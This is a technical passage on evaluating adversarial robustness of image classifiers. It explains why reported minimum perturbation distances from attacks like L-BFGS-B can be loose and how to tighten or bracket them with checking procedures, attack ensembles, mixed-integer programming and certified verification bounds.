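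A second attack that works differently can provide direct evidence of whether B is more robust than A. Suppose L-BFGS-B reports distances of 1.05 for A and 1.26 for B. If the second attack lowers these to 1.02 and 1.22, both fall by about 3% and B keeps its lead. If it lowers them to 1.02 and 0.95, B led only because L-BFGS-B overestimated its distance by more than A's. The first outcome doesn't prove that B is more robust, because both attacks may miss the same closer examples, so it also helps to compute exact distances for small versions of the two networks. Training several copies of each network from different random starting weights would show whether the lead is larger than the ordinary variation between training runs.

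### Failed searches and averages

Even with equal slack, an average that leaves out failed searches can be too low or too high, and so can give the wrong ranking. Suppose half of a network's images have a true distance of 1.0 and the other half 3.0, so the true average is 2.0. The average over successes is 1.0 if the search fails on all the distant images, and 3.0 if gradient masking makes it fail on all the near ones instead.

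Carlini and Wagner compared different losses, including one that uses the difference between softmax probabilities instead of logits. They averaged the distances over successful attacks only.

| Target class | Success, probability loss | Mean L2, probability loss | Success, logit margin | Mean L2, logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 80% | 4.55 | 100% | 1.94 |
| Random | 44% | 3.22 | 100% | 3.47 |
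| Hardest | 18% | 2.93 | 100% | 6.03 |

With the probability loss, the average distance falls as the targets get harder, because the attack succeeds on fewer images and only the successes are averaged. For the hardest targets, the average is less than half that of the logit margin, although the probability loss is clearly the worse of the two. Comparing two defences by average distance is just as misleading if the attack fails more often on one of them.

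*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) avoids the problem by counting a failed search as an infinite distance and an already misclassified image as zero, then reporting the median. The median stays finite as long as fewer than half of the searches fail. It is still an upper bound on the true median, because replacing each true distance with an equal or larger number can't lower the median.

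Researchers can still average over all the images if, when a search fails, they record the distance to the nearest test image with a different predicted label. Any such image counts as an adversarial example under the definition of d*, even if it looks nothing like the original, so the distance is a valid, finite upper bound on d*, though usually a very loose one.

Comparisons of average distance need to treat misclassified images consistently. In the 2013 paper's table, the most strongly regularised linear classifier had the largest average distortion, 0.14, but it misclassified 21.2% of training images. If the average counts those images as zero, the average over the correctly classified ones is 0.14/0.788 ≈ 0.18. The 100-100-10 network made no training errors, so its average would be 0.058 either way. The linear classifier also misclassified 20% of test images, so ranking by distance alone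 would put the least accurate model first.

### What a full distance curve adds

A curve of accuracy against perturbation size, like those behind AttackBench's scores, shows the share of images whose reported distance is larger than each size ε. If some searches fail, the curve levels off above zero, at a height equal to the share of images for which the search failed.

The average distance is the area under this curve, so it doesn't show the curve's shape. Suppose every image has a distance of 1.0 on network A, while on network B half have 0.4 and half have 1.8. B ranks first because its average is 1.1. But for perturbations between 0.4 and 1.0, A classifies every image correctly and B only half of them. B is better only between 1.0 and 1.8. Even when every distance is exact, which network is more robust depends on how large a perturbation the attacker can use.

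Comparing the two networks image by image reveals changes that averages and curves don't show. In 7 of the 35 cases that Carlini and colleagues solved for both networks, the true distance was smaller after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

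## How to test whether a reported distance is tight

For most networks the true minimum distance d* is unknown, so we can't directly measure how far a reported distance lies above it. One indirect test is to search for a closer adversarial example, which lowers the upper bound if one is found. The other is to prove that none exists within some smaller distance, which gives a lower bound. Searching usually takes less computation and works on networks of any size, so it makes sense to start there.

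### A checking procedure

Each of these steps addresses a different error, and the later ones generally take more computation.

1. Check the final image again. Store it in the format and precision that the claim is about, confirm that every pixel is within its bounds, and run the network once more. This exposes invalid results, including examples that rounding has undone.
2. Keep the closest misclassified image from the whole search. The optimiser's last point may be farther away, or may have gone back to the original label.
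3. Bisect the segment between the original and the saved image. This removes excess length left by a poor penalty constant or a required logit margin. Then repeat the first check, because the image now lies next to the boundary, where rounding can easily restore the old label.
4. Record the exit status and iteration count of every run, including the failures. They show which runs reached a limit and which never left the original image.
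5. Change one setting at a time. If tighter tolerances or double precision lower the distance, the solver was stopping early. If a new starting point or target label lowers it, the search had settled on the wrong stretch of boundary.
6. Run attacks of a different kind and keep the smallest valid distance for each image. This can reveal errors that all the L-BFGS-B runs share, such as those caused by the loss.

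The last step must take the smallest distance for each image before averaging. If one attack returns 1.0 and 2.0 on two images and another returns 2.0 and 1.0, each attack averages 1.5, but the smallest distances average 1.0.

The first check needs a rule for borderline cases. VNN-COMP, an annual competition between programs that prove or refute statements about neural networks, tightened its rule in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the limits by no more than a small tolerance. Allowing inputs slightly outside their limits changes the problem, so one program could correctly prove that no counterexample exists while another got credit for finding one.

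The organisers now require the input to satisfy its limits exactly, and they recompute the output with a specified version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the program still gets its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another program's proof. A similar rule would suit reported distances. It would allow no tolerance on the pixel bounds and flag any example whose label depends on a logit difference of less than about 10⁻⁴.

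### Contradictions between an attack's own results

Rerunning the same attack with an added constraint can reveal that a reported distance is loose. The constraint can't make the true minimum smaller, so if the constrained run finds a closer adversarial example, the original distance wasn't tight.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) took attacks with a fixed L1 budget and capped the change to any single pixel value. On an ImageNet vision transformer, a cap of 4/255 raised APGD's success rate from 63.5% to 67.25%. Every capped perturbation was also available to the uncapped attack, which must have missed successful perturbations for at least 3.75% of the images. The capped runs also used a different projection method, so the cap may not explain the improvement, but either way the uncapped result overstated the network's robustness.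 The same test is easy to run with L-BFGS-B, because a cap only requires narrower bounds on each pixel value.

Comparing distances across norms gives another check. Any perturbation's L1.5 norm is at least as large as its L2 norm, which is at least as large as its L8 norm, so the minimum distances must follow the same order. Liang and colleagues confirmed this order for their solver's results on 60 CIFAR-10 images. A stricter check is to measure every perturbation in every norm. If the example from an L∞ attack has a smaller L2 norm than the one from the L2 attack, the L2 distance wasn't tight.

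Liang and colleagues also re-attacked the 60 images at fixed radii of 0.8 and 1.2 times each reported distance. If a reported distance is tight, the attack at 0.8 times that distance should fail. It succeeded on one image in L1.5 and four in L8, so those five reported distances were at least 25% too high.

At 1.2, the attack should always succeed, because the original search had already found an example closer than that. It failed on 13% of the images in L1.5 and 1% in L8, which is how often the check missed an existing example. The 13% failure rate makes the good L1.5 result at 0.8 less reassuring.

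### Solvers that treat the label as a constraint

The penalty method replaces the label condition with a loss, and many of its errors come from that replacement. A solver that accepts general constraints can work on the original problem:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 and (highest other logit at x′) ≥ (source logit at x′).

This problem has no penalty constant to search for. In the three-class example from the discussion of the penalty constant, its exact solution is (1, 0), which has the true minimum norm of 1, while the best result with cross-entropy had a norm of 1.079.

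Liang and colleagues call their method PWCF, for PyGRANSO with constraint-folding. PyGRANSO, the BFGS-based solver for functions with kinks, solves small quadratic programs at each iteration to choose its direction. These programs get harder as the number of constraints grows, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with two bounds each. Constraint-folding replaces these 6,144 bounds with one constraint that permits the same images. It computes how far each value lies outside its bounds, takes the L2 norm of those amounts, and requires the result to be zero.

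For L∞, PWCF adds a variable t, requires every change to be at most t, and minimises t, which avoids using the norm's gradient. The scale of t can also affect the reported distance. In one example without rescaling, the line search failed at around the 25th iteration, leaving a much larger distance than the rescaled run found. Liang and colleagues fixed this by minimising t√n, where n is the number of values in the image.

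PWCF runs briefly from ten random starting points and continues only the most promising run, to reduce the risk of a poor local minimum. The table compares its average distances with those of Croce and Hein's FAB attack. The last column gives the standard deviation of the per-image difference between the two methods' distances.

| Dataset | Norm | FAB | PWCF | Spread of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
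| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 13.92 | 12.02 | 5.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.0298 | 0.0298 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet-100 | L1 | 435.4 | 408.1 | 70.55 |
| ImageNet-100 | L2 | 6.75 | 6.71 | 0.758 |
| ImageNet-100 | L∞ | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.002 |

PWCF did clearly better in L1, and the two were about equal in L2 and L∞. But two attacks with nearly equal averages can both be loose, because their distances can differ widely on individual images. For L2 on CIFAR-10, the averages differ by 2%, but the spread of the per-image differences is a quarter of the average distance. If those differences were normally distributed, taking the smaller distance for each image would lower the average to about 0.91. The reduction would be smaller if a few unusual images caused most of the spread.

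PyGRANSO reports two quality measures for each solution. The constraint violation shows how far the image is from meeting the label condition and the pixel bounds. The stationarity measure shows how close the solution is to a point where, to first order, no small move would shorten the perturbation without breaking a constraint. These measures make some failures obvious. For example, L-BFGS-B can return the original image and report convergence, but PyGRANSO's constraint violation would show that this image doesn't meet the label condition.

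Small values of both measures indicate a local solution, which may not be the global one. In the one-ReLU network from the discussion of local minima, r = 3 and r = −1 are both stationary and satisfy the constraints, but only r = −1 gives the true distance of 1. Small values also don't guarantee a valid example. Liang and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.01 for each measure, so the final image may fall slightly short of the boundary or slightly outside the pixel range, and it still needs the first check in the procedure.

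### The smallest distance from a pool of attacks

The last step of the procedure doesn't specify which attacks to run or for how long. Scionis and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026. They ran seven minimum-distance attacks on 30 defended networks, with extra runs from random starting points and runs aimed at the nine most likely wrong labels. They took the smallest distance that any attack found for each image and called the set of these distances the attack frontier.

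Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they built smaller ensembles with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries (forward or backward passes) per image. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack most improves AttackBench's optimality score per extra query. This score is measured against the frontier. They chose the ensembles using 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13.

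An attack that does well alone may add little to an ensemble. DDN was one of AttackBench's strongest L2 attacks, but none of the L2 ensembles includes it, probably because the other attacks found examples at least as close on most of the images where DDN did well. The 4,000-query ensemble, for example, gives 1,000 queries to ALMA, 1,400 to PDGD and 1,600 to two variants of APGD.

Scionis and colleagues then compared their ensembles with AutoAttack. AutoAttack tests one radius at a time, so they ran it at ten radii per network and joined the results with straight lines to get a full curve. The table shows the number of test networks, out of 13, on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

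| Norm | Full curve, 4,000 queries | Full curve, 12,000 queries | Standard radius, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| L∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The full-curve scores favour the ensembles somewhat, because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks and that pool doesn't include AutoAttack. The comparison at the standard radius avoids this bias because it counts only the images that each method fooled. There, the ensembles still do better in L2, but AutoAttack does better in L∞. The largest L2 difference was on an ImageNet defence that kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query ensemble. A varied ensemble of minimum-distance attacks therefore seems a better choice than AutoAttack for measuring L2 distances.

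The frontier is only the best result from one pool, not d*. AutoAttack's L∞ results show that the ensembles miss closer examples. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 32.2%, compared with 33.1% for the 12,000-query ensemble. So for at least nine of the 1,000 images, AutoAttack found an adversarial example within that radius and the ensemble didn't.

All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so gradient masking could make them all fail on the same images. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding attacks that use only the network's outputs. A new attack can only lower the frontier or leave it unchanged, so the score of an unchanged distance can fall when the pool grows.

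### Exact minima from mixed-integer programming

For small enough ReLU networks, mixed-integer programming can prove that a reported distance is the minimum, which attacks can't do no matter how many fail to find a smaller one. Mixed-integer programming solves problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1.

Suppose a ReLU unit has input z, which must lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues represent its output y with a variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

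y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 0 these conditions force y = 0, and with a = 1 they force y = z. The rest of the network is linear, so the solver can minimise the distance over all combinations of on and off units. It avoids checking every combination separately by discarding any group that can't contain a closer example than the best found so far.

In the one-ReLU network, the nearest label change is at r = 3 when the unit is off and at r = −1 when it is on. The solver checks both cases, so it returns a distance of 1, while descent from the original image returns 3.

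*FormuEvo* (2026), which uses language models to look for formulations that solvers can handle faster, includes the minimum-distance problem among its test cases. It sets up the problem for one wrong label at a time and requires only that this label's logit reach the true label's. Solving it for every wrong label and taking the smallest distance gives the untargeted d*.

The difficulty of the search depends less on the total number of units than on how many could be either on or off within the search region. In one digit network with 48,064 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues could prove for all but about 312 of them, on average, that the unit stays on or stays off when no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Training also matters. For two networks with the same 4,804-unit design, the search took 3.5 and 136 seconds per image, and the slower network had more than four times as many undecided units. A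 good attack can help because a smaller upper bound on the distance leaves a smaller region to search.

Tjeng and colleagues used their solver to measure what PGD misses at a fixed L∞ radius. The table covers four digit classifiers of the same design, each trained to resist changes up to the radius shown. "Error" is the share of test images that the network misclassifies before or after an attack. The last column counts only images that the network originally classified correctly and that have an adversarial example within the radius.

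| Radius | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At the largest radius, PGD missed more than two in five of the images it could have fooled. That figure is a share of images, so it doesn't measure how far a reported distance lies above the minimum. When Marro and Lombardi used the same solver to check distances, the best of seven attacks overestimated the minimum by only 2% to 4% on average. The Reluplex study found larger gaps for a single attack.

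PGD's success rate fell sharply when an image's minimum distance was close to the permitted radius. The check at 0.8 times the reported distance is therefore most likely to miss a closer example when the reported distance is only slightly more than 25% too high, because the minimum distance is then just below the radius.

### Certified lower bounds for larger networks

When the exact problem is too hard to solve, a verifier can replace the network with a simpler version that allows every output the real network could produce, and some others. If the simpler version never changes its label within a radius ρ, neither does the real network, so ρ is a certified lower bound on d*.

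The simplest version, interval arithmetic, tracks only the smallest and largest possible values of each quantity. In the one-ReLU network, the margin is m(r) = (r − 3) + ReLU(−5r − 1). If r is between −ρ and ρ, the term r − 3 is at most ρ − 3, and for ρ above 0.2, the ReLU's output is at most 5ρ − 1. The margin is therefore at most 6ρ − 4, which is negative for any ρ below 2/3, so d* is at least 2/3.

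The bound is loose because one term reaches its maximum at r = ρ and the other at r = −ρ, so they can't both reach it at once. Splitting the problem into two cases gives m ≤ ρ − 3 when the unit is off and m ≤ 4ρ − 4 when it is on. Both bounds are negative up to ρ = 1, so the lower bound on the distance now equals the true minimum. Branch and bound repeats such splits and bounds each case separately.

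Lower bounds computed without splitting can be far below the true distance on trained networks. Tjeng and colleagues compared several certified lower bounds with the exact minimum on small digit-classification networks. In L∞, the best bound was less than half the true distance, and the gap was larger for deeper networks. Training a network to suit the verifier can make the bounds much tighter, but that doesn't help when measuring an existing network.

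Verification has become much faster since the first exact methods. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that Reluplex could take a few hours on one input to a network with 300 hidden units. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, computes bounds on GPUs and combines them with branch and bound. It still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

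These are some of the image classifiers in the 2026 competition.

| Network | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The sizes describe the problems organisers give to verifiers, not necessarily the ones verifiers can solve. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, which is far easier to verify than a problem where every pixel can change. The vision transformer problems let each pixel change by only one brightness level. Each problem is also a yes-or-no question about a fixed region, so finding a minimum distance requires solving several. It would be unwise to count on a useful lower bound for a large photograph classifier when every pixel can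 change.

### How to read a bracket

Suppose an attack finds a valid example at distance 1.1, and a verifier proves that none exists within 0.8. Then the true minimum distance d* satisfies 0.8 ≤ d* ≤ 1.1. The reported distance of 1.1 may be exactly right, and at worst it is 37.5% too high, since 1.1/0.8 = 1.375. An attacker allowed perturbations up to 1.2 can change the label, one limited to 0.7 can't, and whether 1.0 is enough is unknown.

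Unlike a confidence interval, the bracket is certain to contain d* if the proof and the example are both correct, and there is no reason to think d* is near the middle. However, many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs in finite precision, so an image extremely close to the boundary may not be classified as the proof implies.

Running the verifier at a radius of 0.95 can narrow the bracket. A proof would raise the lower end to 0.95, while a counterexample at 0.93 would lower the upper end to 0.93. Either result would leave an error of at most about 16%, but a timeout would leave the bracket unchanged. Five such halvings would reduce its width from 0.3 to less than 0.01, though the queries usually get harder as the radius approaches d*.

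The upper and lower bounds on d* must refer to the same image and norm, but they don't need identical conditions. A lower bound proved without the pixel bounds is still valid, because adding them can only rule out perturbations. An attack that ignores the pixel bounds doesn't give a valid upper bound. A targeted example for any one wrong label gives an upper bound on the untargeted d*, but the lower bound needs a proof that covers every wrong label.

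Brackets can also sometimes show which of two networks is more robust on an image, which attacks alone can't do. If network A's bracket is 0.8 to 1.1 and network B's is 1.2 to 1.9, B is more robust on that image. If B's is 1.0 to 1.9, the order is unknown, even though B's reported distance is much larger.

Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can't raise the new defence's curve, so rejecting it early saves computation. But a stronger attack could also lower the established defence's curve, and only a lower bound on that curve would prove which defence is better.

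Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends separately gives a bracket for the average distance over many images. An image with no proven lower bound can be included with a lower end of zero.

### Where L-BFGS-B is still useful

L-BFGS-B suits small, smooth models. For a two-class linear classifier, the penalty method can reach the exact minimum, so a careful search should come very close to d*. Small sigmoid networks are also smooth, but they can have several local minima and need the full procedure.

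L-BFGS-B can also be used to check distances found by other attacks. It estimates curvature, so it may reach different parts of the decision boundary than first-order methods do. The Adversarial Frontiers pool contains only first-order methods, and there appears to be no dedicated quasi-Newton attack from 2025 or 2026. Adding L-BFGS-B can't make the result worse as long as each image keeps its smallest valid distance. One can first test on a few dozen images whether it improves the result often enough to justify the computation.

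The third use of L-BFGS-B is to solve smaller problems inside another method, as in the Brendel–Bethge attack. SobolBox, a VNN-COMP entrant, instead samples inputs across the permitted region and refines the promising ones with L-BFGS-B and a global search method. Any counterexample it finds is easy to check. If it finds none and the observed output range excludes a violation, SobolBox may report that the property holds. Its developer describes these negative answers as high-confidence but unsound, since the search may have missed inputs that violate the property. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one.
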